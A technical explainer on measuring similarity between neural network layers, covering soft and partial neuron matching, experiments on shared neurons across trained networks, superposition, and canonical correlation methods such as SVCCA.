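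Both distances are metrics, meaning they are symmetric, are zero only for layers that an allowed transformation makes identical, and satisfy the triangle inequality (the distance from X to Y is at most the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y). Williams and colleagues attribute this to the allowed transformations preserving distances and forming a group, which means that one can combine and reverse them without leaving the set. Aligning Y to X therefore gives the same distance as aligning X to Y. Semi-matching lacks this symmetry because one can't reverse an assignment that sends two neurons to the same partner.

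The triangle inequality matters when one compares many networks at once. Clustering methods, for example, rely on the fact that two networks close to a third can't be far from each other.

### Layers of different widths

Matching neurons with a permutation requires two layers of the same width. Williams and colleagues make widths equal by adding columns of zeros to the narrower layer or by reducing both layers to the same number of principal components. Neither method works well for matching single neurons, because the correlation with a column of zeros is undefined and a principal component is a mixture of neurons.

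Khosla and Williams generalize the matching itself. They start from the fact that, for a permutation, the squared matching distance is the sum of the squared distances between paired neurons. If Pᵢⱼ again marks the pairs, this is

matching distance² = min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

As before, allowing fractional weights does not change the minimum when the widths are equal. But fractional weights also make sense when they differ. If X has Nx neurons and Y has Ny, the soft matching distance is

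soft matching distance² = min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where no weight is negative, each row of P sums to 1/Nx and each column sums to 1/Ny.

This is a transport problem in which each neuron in X supplies 1/Nx of the total mass and each neuron in Y receives 1/Ny. Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved from xᵢ to yⱼ, and the optimal plan minimizes the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the squared distance between the two neurons' response patterns. For example, if X has two neurons and Y has three, each xᵢ supplies 1/2 and each yⱼ receives 1/3. One possible plan moves 1/3 from x₁ to y₁, 1/6 from x₁ to y₂, 1/6 from x₂ to y₂, and 1/3 from x₂ to y₃. When both layers have N neurons, some optimal plan is always a permutation matrix divided by N, so the soft matching distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √N.

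For centered columns of length 1, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2r(x, y). The weights add up to 1, so the plan with the lowest cost is also the plan with the highest weighted correlation. Khosla and Williams call this maximum the soft matching correlation score:

soft matching score = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ r(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The squared distance is then 2 minus twice the score. With equal widths, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. It can be negative, although Khosla and Williams describe it as lying between zero and one. For example, two single-neuron layers with responses a and −a have a score of −1.

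The soft matching distance treats a layer as a distribution of response patterns. It is a case of the 2-Wasserstein distance from optimal transport, which measures how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It is therefore symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. The layers [a, b] and [a, a, b, b] have distance zero, but comparing [a, b] with [a, a, b] gives a score of 5/6. This is because b holds half the weight in the first layer and only a third in the second, so a sixth of the total weight has to move from b to a. The score depends on the share of neurons with each pattern, so in Li and colleagues' example of six face filters against five, some of the loss would remain.

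#### Why a wide layer can look similar to everything

Khosla and Williams give an example that shows a flaw in semi-matching. Networks X and Y have three neurons each, and no neuron in X correlates with any in Y. Network Z has six neurons, one copy of each neuron in X and Y.

| Comparison | Semi-matching | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|
| X with Y | 0 | 0 |
| X with Z | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y with Z | 1 | 0.5 |

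Semi-matching from X to Z or from Y to Z gives a score of 1, as if the layers were identical, although X and Y have nothing in common. A layer with more neurons is more likely to contain a good match for any given neuron, and semi-matching doesn't penalize the neurons left over. Matching in the other direction, from Z to X, gives 0.5 because three of the six neurons in Z have no counterpart in X. A score that pairs each neuron of the narrower layer with a different neuron in the wider one, and ignores the rest, has the same fault, giving 1 for both X with Z and Y with Z.

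Soft matching must assign all of each neuron's weight. Each neuron in X has weight 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The other 1/6 must go to neurons copied from Y, which have zero correlation with it, so the weighted correlations sum to 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. The distances are then 1 from X to Z, 1 from Z to Y and √2 ≈ 1.41 from X to Y, which satisfy the triangle inequality. Converting the semi-matching scores to distances in the same way would give 0, 0 and 1.41, which violate it.

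Solving the transport problem takes time of order p³ log p for two layers of p neurons, only slightly more than a one-to-one matching.

Papers use the name "soft matching" for different scores. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses the transport plan to blend the neurons of one layer, then correlates each blend with a neuron of the other. Suppose one layer has neurons a and b, and the other has the single neuron (a + b)/√2. Khosla and Williams's score is 0.707, the average of two equal correlations. Blending first gives 1, because the blend (a + b)/2 correlates perfectly with the single neuron. The blended version therefore partly rewards mixing, which neuron matching is meant to exclude.

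The same work scores Procrustes alignment by the average correlation between aligned neurons, which puts it on the same scale as permutation matching. But Procrustes picks the rotation that minimizes squared distance, which may not maximize the average correlation. A permutation can therefore have a higher average correlation, even though the Procrustes distance never exceeds the matching distance.

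### Leaving some neurons unmatched

Soft matching penalizes every neuron without a counterpart, including any that carry only noise. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) therefore matches only a fraction s of the total weight. Each row of P may sum to less than 1/Nx and each column to less than 1/Ny, as long as all the weights sum to s. Neurons whose rows or columns are nearly zero count as unmatched.

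In the three-by-three example above, s = 1 gives the one-to-one average of 0.583. With s = 2/3, the method keeps two pairs, x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁, which average 0.625. With s = 1/3, it keeps only x₁ with y₁, which has a correlation of 0.7. That pair is not in the full matching, whose best pair has a correlation of 0.65. Partial matching can therefore give a different result from matching all neurons and then discarding the worst pairs.

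This difference also shows up in trained networks. Kapoor and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different starting weights and tried several ways to identify the neurons that align worst. The reference method removed one neuron at a time and recomputed the soft matching after each removal, which is very slow. Removing the neurons that partial matching left out gave almost the same alignment scores as the reference method. Ranking neurons by their correlations after a single full matching did much worse.

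To choose the fraction s, Kapoor and colleagues compute the matching cost for a range of values and look for an elbow, where the cost begins to rise sharply as more neurons must be matched. They tested this on simulated layers of 120 and 190 neurons, of which 100 in each were true counterparts and the rest were noise. Matching all the true pairs requires s = 100/190 ≈ 0.53, but the elbow was at about 0.47, so the method matched slightly too few neurons. When the cost rises smoothly, there is no clear elbow, and the chosen value often lands at one end of the range. In that case, they suggest summarizing the whole curve, for example by the area under it.

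Another simulation compared a reference layer of 100 neurons with two candidates. Candidate A contained a counterpart for every reference neuron, plus 60 noise neurons. Candidate B had 100 neurons, 80 of which matched the reference. Soft matching scored B higher (0.415, against 0.339 for A), while partial matching scored A higher (0.715, against 0.645 for B).

Whether the method should leave out neurons without a counterpart depends on what those neurons are. In brain recordings, a main motivation for the method, they may be faulty measurements. The activations of an artificial network contain no measurement error, so a neuron without a counterpart may be a real difference between two training runs, and leaving it out hides that difference. Merging methods can treat such neurons separately without discarding them. Khan and colleagues describe one, ZipIt!, which merges only neurons with highly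 correlated activations and keeps the others unchanged.

Partial matching also violates the triangle inequality. In the example of X, Y and Z, setting s = 1/2 allows half the weight of each neuron in X to be matched to its copy in Z, with the rest left unmatched. The matched part then has an average correlation of 1. The same holds for Y and Z, so the wide layer again scores as identical to two layers that have nothing in common. A partial matching score is therefore hard to interpret without the value of s.

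## What neuron matching finds

Two separately trained image classifiers share many neurons in their first layers, but in the middle layers most neurons have no close match in the other network. The first large matching experiment showed this in 2015. Later researchers disagree about whether the overlap is larger or smaller than expected, mainly because they use different baselines.

### The 2015 experiments

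Li and colleagues trained four ImageNet classifiers that follow the design of AlexNet, each with five convolutional layers named conv1 to conv5. The table gives the share of neurons in one network that had no partner in another with a correlation above 0.5.

| Layer | Neurons | Share without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
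| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

Only about 30 of the 384 neurons in conv4 exceeded a correlation of 0.5. This is a low threshold, since at 0.5 one neuron in a pair accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance.

In conv1, the correlations between best partners ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching chose the same partner for most neurons, especially the well-matched ones. Li and colleagues also looked at the image patches that activated each neuron most. The best-matched neurons had almost perfect counterparts, while the worst-matched ones responded to patterns for which the other network had no single neuron. Using mutual information instead of correlation changed little, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same, so nonlinear relationships between single neurons probably don't explain the poor matches.

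A neuron with no one-to-one match in another network might still correspond to a small group of neurons there. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from all the neurons in the same layer of the other. They added an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. The resulting map used an average of 4.7 neurons to predict each target in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2.

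In conv1, the small groups' prediction error was 0.235, compared with 0.170 for a map without a penalty and 0.517 with the strongest penalty, which probably left the map almost no weights. The small groups therefore removed a little over half of the error. In conv2, the corresponding errors were 0.392, 0.372 and 0.514, so the groups removed only about a quarter. These neurons predicted their target rather poorly, so the low average of 2.5 neurons per target does not show a close correspondence.

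From conv3 onwards, the maps predicted badly even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why. In conv5, a moderate penalty lowered the error from 0.484 to 0.436, which suggests that the problem was partly in how the maps were fitted. If training had found the map that best fit the training data, a penalty could not have improved that fit, so the unpenalized map was either not fully trained or overfitted. The poor predictions in these layers are therefore weak evidence that the networks had learned different things.

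Li and colleagues related the results to an old debate over whether neural networks use local or distributed codes. In a local code, each feature has its own neuron. In a fully distributed code, the neurons are only arbitrary axes for a large subspace, and predicting one network's neurons from another's takes a dense map that uses nearly all of them. They concluded that conv1 and conv2 mix a local code with a slightly distributed one. Some neurons recur individually and others in small groups, such as four neurons in each network that span similar four-dimensional subspaces.

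### Matching groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, defined precisely what it means for groups of neurons to match. A group from one network matches a group from another if weighted sums of either group can reproduce every neuron in the other, up to a relative error ε. The next layer works with weighted sums of neurons, so two groups that match exactly can supply it with the same information.

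The largest match is easy to find. The algorithm starts with both full layers and removes any neuron that the other side cannot reproduce. Each removal may make further neurons impossible to reproduce, so the algorithm repeats the check until there are no more neurons to remove. Wang and colleagues then break this maximum match down into simple matches, which cannot be assembled from smaller matches. The layers agree neuron by neuron if most simple matches contain one neuron from each network, but only as populations if the simple matches are large. With a small ε, the only match between the base and rotated toy layers includes every neuron in both, so it is a simple match with two neurons on each side.

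Wang and colleagues found that almost all convolutional layers had very low similarity by this measure, which they say contradicts the common expectation. This result is more pessimistic than Li and colleagues' because it covers groups of neurons of any size.

*Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) criticized the measure itself. A toy example shows one way it can mislead. Suppose one layer has the neurons (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the other has (a + c)/√2 and (a − c)/√2. Both layers contain the pattern a, which makes up half of each layer's variance. The other half of every neuron's variance comes from a pattern that the other layer lacks, b in the first layer and c in the second. With a small ε, the algorithm therefore removes all four neurons, and the maximum match is empty. Two layers can share much of their variance and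 still have no match if every neuron mixes shared and unshared patterns.

### Rotated and untrained networks as baselines

A matching score is hard to judge without a baseline, because matching always picks the best of many correlations. Khosla and Williams compared trained networks with rotated versions of themselves and concluded that networks converge on similar axes. Brown and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by comparing trained networks with untrained ones.

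#### The gradual-rotation test

Khosla and Williams tested whether two networks' representations match better on their own neuron axes than on arbitrary ones. They drew a random rotation Q and applied its fractional powers Q^α to one network's representation X. At α = 0, X is unchanged, at α = 1 it is fully rotated, and values in between rotate it part of the way. For each α, they computed the soft matching score between XQ^α and the other network's representation Y.

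If the axes of X had no particular relation to those of Y, rotating X would make no systematic difference. In fact the score fell gradually as the rotation increased. This happened in early and late convolutional layers, and for three kinds of pairs:

- two ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights
- a ResNet20 and a VGG16, which have different architectures
- a network trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten

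The test controls for the information in the layer, because a rotation keeps all distances between inputs. It is therefore good evidence that the axes of separately trained networks are related, but weaker evidence that individual neurons have partners. Suppose every neuron in both networks responds to the overall contrast of the image, plus a component of equal variance that no other neuron shares. Any pair of neurons across the two networks then has a correlation of 0.5, so no neuron has a special partner.

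Suppose each network has two such neurons, and we rotate one network's pair by 45 degrees. One rotated neuron is proportional to the sum of the original two and has a correlation of 0.577 with either neuron in the other network. The other is proportional to their difference, so the contrast cancels and the correlation is 0. The score falls from 0.5 to 0.289. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, a shared component like this is plausible in real layers, and it could account for part of the decline.

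#### Trained and untrained pairs

Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, up to 32 times the standard width, and found that the correlation between matched neurons, averaged over all layers, stayed nearly constant as the networks got wider. In theory, two infinitely wide networks have the same neurons up to their order, because the randomness of the starting weights averages out. If real networks approached this limit, the correlation would rise towards 1 with width.

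Brown and colleagues also matched pairs of networks with random, untrained weights. Except in the narrowest networks, the untrained pairs had higher matched correlations than the trained ones. They take this as evidence against convergence, since training seems to produce neurons that vary more from run to run than random neurons do.

Untrained networks can also appear highly similar under other measures. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of two language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base. Linear CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.8 for the untrained versions. A measure based on which inputs are close neighbours gave the opposite ranking, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and about 0.05 for the untrained versions. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA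 to a few very large activations in the trained models.

Untrained neurons probably resemble each other because they apply random weights to the same images, and so respond mostly to whatever varies most in the images, such as brightness. Training makes neurons more selective, and two selective neurons are less correlated than two unselective ones unless they select for nearly the same thing. Some learned features could therefore recur across networks even if the matching score is lower after training.

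The two groups' findings are compatible. For example, matched neurons could correlate at 0.4 in a trained pair of networks on its own axes, 0.2 in the same pair after a rotation, and 0.5 in an untrained pair. The drop after rotation would show that the trained networks' axes are related, and the untrained pair's 0.5 would show that training did not raise the correlation between matched neurons. Applying the gradual rotation to untrained pairs as well would help separate what training adds from what the architecture and the images already produce.

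### Averaging matched networks

Some of the most optimistic claims about shared neurons come from experiments on weights. If two networks have the same neurons in a different order, reordering one of them should make their weights nearly equal, and the average of the two sets of weights should work about as well as either network. Researchers test this with the loss barrier, which is the largest increase in loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

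barrier = max over α of [ℓ(αA + (1 − α)B) − αℓ(A) − (1 − α)ℓ(B)],

where A and B are the weights, ℓ is the loss and α runs from 0 to 1. Two networks with almost no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity. For wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, earlier work had found that reordering reduces the barrier to less than 2 percentage points of classification error. For networks trained on ImageNet, the barrier also shrinks with width but stays quite large.

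Brown and colleagues show that these low barriers overstate how similar the neurons are. As width increased, the barrier between reordered networks fell, but the correlation between matched neurons did not change. The barrier fell even when they left the neurons in their original order. When they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same magnitude, the loss in accuracy also shrank with width, although a random network has no learned neurons to share. Wide networks evidently tolerate a lot of noise in their weights, and averaging in another trained network's weights may do little more than add noise.

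If many networks were reorderings of one common set of neurons, a single reordering of each network would align all of them at once. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that earlier experiments had not tested this. Those experiments found a separate reordering for each pair of networks, so the reorderings for A and B, B and C, and A and C may not be consistent with one another.

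Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that they might. Aligning two networks to an unrelated third network lowered the barrier between the two, and the effect grew with width. They also found that one reordering works for a pair of networks throughout training. But these results rely on the same barrier measure, so wide networks' tolerance to noise may also contribute to them.

### Stitching by reordering neurons

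Stitching can test whether matched neurons have the same function by passing one network's activations through a connecting map into the later layers of another and measuring the accuracy. Godfrey and colleagues restricted this map to the symmetries of the ReLU, so it could only reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. If two networks differ only by such a change, the map connects them without loss of accuracy.

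They stitched 32 pairs of small convolutional networks, which had an average accuracy of 91.3% on CIFAR-10. With an unrestricted linear map plus a constant shift, the combined networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. With only reordering and rescaling, the combined networks lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at every layer but one. The loss increased up to the third ReLU layer and was smaller at the last one. This resembles the pattern Li and colleagues found in AlexNet, where matches were worst in conv4.

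A loss below 10 points is small for such a limited map. Godfrey and colleagues compared it with low-rank maps, which first compress the layer to a few directions. The low-rank maps did much worse, even though a map with a single direction already has about twice as many adjustable numbers as a rescaling of the channels. But reordering still did clearly worse than the unrestricted map, so the networks were not simply reordered copies of each other.

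This result suggests more sharing of neurons than the correlations do. One reason may be that Godfrey and colleagues chose the reordering to minimize the classification loss. Such a reordering could pair the neurons that matter most for the task well and the rest poorly, whereas an average correlation counts every neuron equally.

### Sharing the first layers

If separately trained networks settle on different axes, something early in training may cause the difference. Brown and colleagues tested this by copying the first few layers of a trained network into a second network, freezing them, and training the second network's remaining layers from new random weights.

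Freezing just two blocks of layers raised the matched correlation considerably, both in ConvNeXt image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The networks also became easier to stitch with no map at all, which requires each neuron to have the same position as well as the same function. (Part of the rise in correlation may be automatic if the average includes the frozen layers, since these are identical in both networks.)

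Brown and colleagues had suspected that the residual stream was the cause, because it might carry the axes of the shared layers forward. To test this, they removed the nonlinearity that normally acts on the stream in a ResNet-20, so that every layer could add to it and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The results were about the same as in the ordinary network, which suggests this property of the stream is not the cause.

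These experiments suggest that neurons in later layers depend heavily on those in earlier layers. Once two networks have the same early features, their later layers develop more similar features too. The experiments also offer a practical way to make neurons comparable across training runs, which could help researchers apply an explanation of one network to another.

### Neurons that recur in many networks

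An average over all neurons can hide a small group that recurs reliably across models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such a group in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They correlated the hidden neurons of one GPT-2 model with those of four others, trained from different random starting weights, over 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference averaged more than 0.5 across the four models.

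Only 1 to 5% of GPT-2 neurons qualified. Most of these had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular word or position in the text. This figure is not directly comparable with the 8% of neurons that had a partner in conv4 of AlexNet, because the rotated baseline makes the GPT-2 test stricter. But both results imply that a typical neuron in these layers has no close counterpart.

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes "Rosetta neurons", which recur in image models with different architectures, training methods and tasks. They show that networks can converge on the same neuron, but not what share of all neurons recur in this way.

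Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared dozens of image models in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. One-to-one and soft matching gave lower scores than rotations or linear maps, but the scores were still well above chance. Nearly all of the agreement appeared during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy levelled off. This suggests that much of the agreement comes from the images and the architecture rather than the finished solution to the task. It also fits the high similarity that Brown and colleagues found before any training.

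*Privileged Representational Axes in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Khosla, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports that certain axes recur across people and across trained networks, in both vision and hearing. Earlier, Khosla and Williams had compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures. Linear regression gave a similar ranking for every combination of classifier and brain region, but soft matching distinguished between them. Convolutional networks matched the ventral visual stream, a pathway involved in recognizing objects, better than transformers did, and all the classifiers matched it better than they matched other visual pathways.

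One-to-one correspondence has a looser meaning here, because each measurement in the brain scans covers a voxel, a small volume of tissue that contains a very large number of neurons.

### Split, missing and rotated features

One reason so many neurons have no partner may be that networks divide the same features differently. Suppose one network has a neuron for dogs, and another has one neuron for dogs facing left and one for dogs facing right. If dogs appear in 2% of the images, half of them facing each way, the dog neuron has a correlation of about 0.70 with each of the other two. One-to-one matching can pair it with only one of them, just as it could not pair all six face filters in one network with the five in the other.

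Duplicates cause a similar problem. The layers [a, a, b] and [a, b, b] contain the same features, yet the best one-to-one matching scores only 2/3, because one copy of a must be matched with a copy of b. Semi-matching scores 1 in both directions, but it cannot handle the split dog neuron, which requires a map that can add several neurons together. The sparse maps of Li and colleagues can do this, and their modest success in the first two layers suggests that splitting accounts for some of the matching failures there.

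Other features may exist in only one of the networks. Li and colleagues interpret the worst-matched neurons as rare features that training does not always produce. This is hard to prove because the other network might still represent the feature as a mixture of many neurons. Ruling that out would require showing that no reasonable map can predict the neuron, and the maps for the deeper layers were too unreliable for this. Stitching cannot settle the question either, because a stitched network may keep its accuracy without the feature if the feature contributes little to the task.

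One-to-one matching can fail in layers without a privileged basis even if the networks share every feature, as with the rotated residual streams that McCann compared. The hidden neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied are a fairer test because the nonlinearity is applied to each neuron separately.

### Superposition

A network may also represent more features than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Each feature then has its own direction in activation space, but there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so neurons respond to several unrelated features. Two networks can represent the same features but combine them into neurons differently.

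André Longon, David Klindt and Meenakshi Khosla calculated how much this lowers matching scores in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a neuron that represents one feature has a correlation of 1/√k with a neuron that mixes it equally with k − 1 others, or about 0.58 for k = 3. Under the same assumptions, suppose the neurons in one network pair features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while those in another pair 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The best possible correlation is then 0.5, because neurons that overlap share only one of their two features.

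Longon and colleagues tested whether training produces different combinations of features. They trained small networks to store 64 features, each active 10% of the time, in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Pairs of networks with different starting weights combined the same features differently, and almost no neuron had a partner in the other network whose combination of features correlated above 0.5 with its own.

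The features were recovered with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite a layer's activations on each input as a sum of a few directions from a larger set. Replacing the neurons with these features sharply raised the soft matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. The score fell for the networks with 8 neurons, possibly because the two networks had stored few of the same features.

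They then applied the method to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using pairs of ResNet-50 networks and pairs of vision transformers:

| Network | Middle layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | score fell | score rose |
| Vision transformer | score rose | score rose, by more |

Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers have more complex and sparser features, which makes superposition more likely. In the middle layers of the ResNet-50, many features may already have their own neurons, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits.

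Nobody knows the true features of these classifiers, so the higher scores may arise because the autoencoders construct new features that happen to agree, instead of recovering ones that the networks use. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose also found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different sets of features, which limits how well any two sets of recovered features can match.

Using a population-level measure does not avoid the problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) analyses two networks that encode the same n features in m neurons each, with independent random weights. When m is much smaller than n, linear CKA between them is roughly m/n. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, CKA would be about 0.1, even though one could recover all the features from either network, provided that few enough are active at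 once.

In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features sometimes had a higher CKA than pairs that shared all of them, because the networks with identical features compressed them into fewer neurons.

Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of pretrained image models, including DINO and CLIP. In most cases, sparse features from one model predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This comparison favours the sparse features, because the autoencoders were trained on both models together to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features. Some improvement was therefore likely even without superposition.

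Superposition lowers scores most when two networks combine their features with independent random weights, and less when they combine them in similar ways. Longon and colleagues point out that the shared axes Khosla, Williams and colleagues found need not be interpretable, so networks may converge on similar combinations of features. A neuron could then have a close match in another network even if it responds to several unrelated things.

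## Canonical correlation analysis and its variants SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two layers without pairing their neurons. It finds weighted sums of the neurons in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the neurons in the other. Two networks that divide the same features differently among their neurons can therefore score as similar. Harold Hotelling introduced the method in 1936, and Raghu and colleagues applied it to the layers of deep networks.

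Raghu and colleagues compared two small networks that had learned the same four functions of a single input from different starting weights. The most active neurons in the last hidden layer had very different response curves in the two networks. However, the weighted sums of neuron activations that correlated best between the networks had almost identical curves, apart from their signs. Raghu and colleagues therefore compare the subspaces that the two layers span instead of individual neurons.

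### From two layers to a list of correlations

Let X and Y be centered representations with p₁ and p₂ neurons, where p₁ is the smaller number, and suppose that no neuron is a weighted sum of others in its layer. A set of weights w on the first layer produces the response pattern Xw, and a set of weights v on the second produces Yv. CCA first finds the pair with the highest correlation:

ρ₁ = max over w and v of wᵀXᵀYv / (‖Xw‖ ‖Yv‖).

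CCA then finds the most correlated pair whose response patterns are uncorrelated with those of the first pair, and continues until it has p₁ pairs. Their correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … are the canonical correlations. The first layer's response patterns in these pairs, scaled to length 1, are its canonical variables h₁, h₂ and so on.

The two lengths in the denominator make the maximization awkward, and whitening removes them. Whitening replaces a layer's neurons with the same number of weighted sums that all have length 1 and are uncorrelated with each other:

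Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2).

Any pattern Xw equals Q_X u for u = (XᵀX)^(1/2)w, and its length is simply the length of u. In the same way, Yv equals Q_Y t for some t. The problem becomes

ρ₁ = max of uᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)t over all u and t of length 1.

The singular value decomposition of Q_XᵀQ_Y solves this problem. Its largest singular value is ρ₁, the corresponding singular vectors are the best u and t, and the remaining singular values are the other canonical correlations. Each correlation is the cosine of an angle between the two subspaces. It is 1 for a direction that both layers contain and 0 for a direction with no counterpart in the other layer.

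For example, the base layer [a, b] and the layer [a, (b+c)/√2] are both already white, and Q_XᵀQ_Y has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.707), so their canonical correlations are 1 and 0.707.

There are two common ways to reduce the list to one number:

mean correlation = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … ) / p₁

mean squared correlation = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … ) / p₁ = ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖² / p₁.

Raghu and colleagues use the mean correlation, which is 0.854 in the example. The mean squared correlation, 0.75, has a more direct meaning. Kornblith and colleagues show that it is the share of variance in the whitened first layer that a linear regression on the second layer explains. Here the regression explains all of the variance in a and half of the variance in b.

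### Why order, rotation and stretching drop out

CCA depends only on the subspace that a layer's neurons span. If A is invertible, the neurons of XA are weighted sums of the neurons of X, and vice versa, so both layers span the same subspace. Whitening X and XA gives two orthonormal bases for that subspace, which differ only by an orthogonal matrix B. Replacing X with XA therefore changes Q_XᵀQ_Y to BᵀQ_XᵀQ_Y, which has the same singular values, so the canonical correlations stay the same.

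Reordering, rotating and stretching are all of this kind, so the permuted, rotated and stretched toy layers each score 1 against the base. In the stretched layer, whitening divides 10a by 10 and returns [a, b].

Raghu and colleagues used this invariance to save computation. A convolutional layer with 64 channels and 16 × 16 positions has 16,384 neurons when flattened, and its covariance matrix has about 268 million entries. Applying a Fourier transform to each channel, which replaces positions with spatial frequencies, acts like a rotation and leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. If the data include every shifted copy of each image, and the convolutions wrap around at the edges, different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix splits into 256 blocks of 64 × 64, with about one million entries altogether. Ordinary photographs meet the condition only approximately, but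 they found that the off-block entries were small even without the shifted copies.

### Noise directions count as much as any other

Whitening scales all directions in a layer to the same variance, including those that contributed little. The noise pair, [10a, b] and [10a, c], becomes [a, b] and [a, c]. Its canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5, even though the shared neuron explains 99% of the variance in each layer. Conversely, *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, warns that CCA can find a highly correlated axis between two brain regions that explains very little of the activity.

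Trained networks appear to have many such minor directions. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared a layer at many points during training with the same layer at the end. Many canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off.

Morcos and colleagues then compared an early checkpoint with the one halfway through training, and selected the 100 directions that correlated most strongly between the two and the 100 that correlated least. The top 100 stayed correlated with the layer for the rest of training, while the bottom 100 soon became uncorrelated with it. They conclude that the unstable directions are noise that the network does not need. The timing supports this, since performance levelled off before these directions settled, though removing them would have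 been a more direct test.

### Wide layers all look the same

CCA's other weakness is that it cannot distinguish between layers that are very wide relative to the number of examples, which follows from the small-sample theorem of Kornblith and colleagues. This weakness is worse because reweighting the canonical correlations cannot fix it.

Suppose X and Y are both n × p matrices of rank n, which requires p ≥ n. If a similarity index s is invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every layer Z.

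The proof constructs a transformation that turns X into Y. The n rows of X are independent vectors in p-dimensional space. Adding p − n suitable rows completes them to a basis and gives an invertible p × p matrix X′. The same step turns Y into an invertible matrix Y′. Now let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

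Centering uses up one dimension, which is why three independent neurons are already enough with the four toy inputs. Compare the layer [a, b, c] with

[a+b+c, a−b−c, −a+b−c].

In the second layer, the first neuron has outputs (3, −1, −1, −1)/2, so it singles out input 1, and the other two single out inputs 2 and 3. Each neuron in the first layer instead divides the inputs into two equal groups. CCA still gives the two layers a score of 1, and it would do the same if the second layer were three columns of random numbers, provided they stayed linearly independent after centering.

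Real layers can easily reach this limit. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images, so a meaningful CCA score would need more inputs than the network was trained on. Scores are too high well before a layer reaches the limit.

### SVCCA: discard the weak directions first

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), the method that Raghu and colleagues proposed, removes low-variance directions before applying CCA:

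1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each centered layer.
2. In each layer, keep the smallest number of leading directions that explains 99% of the variance, which is the smallest k with (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ 0.99.
3. Apply CCA to the retained directions and average the canonical correlations over the smaller of the two retained numbers.

In the noise pair, a explains 99.01% of the variance in each layer, so SVCCA drops b and c and gives a score of 1. With a cut-off of 99.5%, SVCCA would keep both directions and the score would fall back to 0.5.

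Published descriptions of the cut-off differ. The main text of Raghu and colleagues' paper refers to 99% of the variance, but the formula in the appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. By that formula, a accounts for only 10/11 (91%) of the total, so the noise pair scores 0.5. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) used the official code, which discards only directions with variance below 10⁻¹⁰ and then averages the canonical correlations up to a default threshold of 0.98. Two SVCCA scores are therefore comparable only if the same rule produced them.

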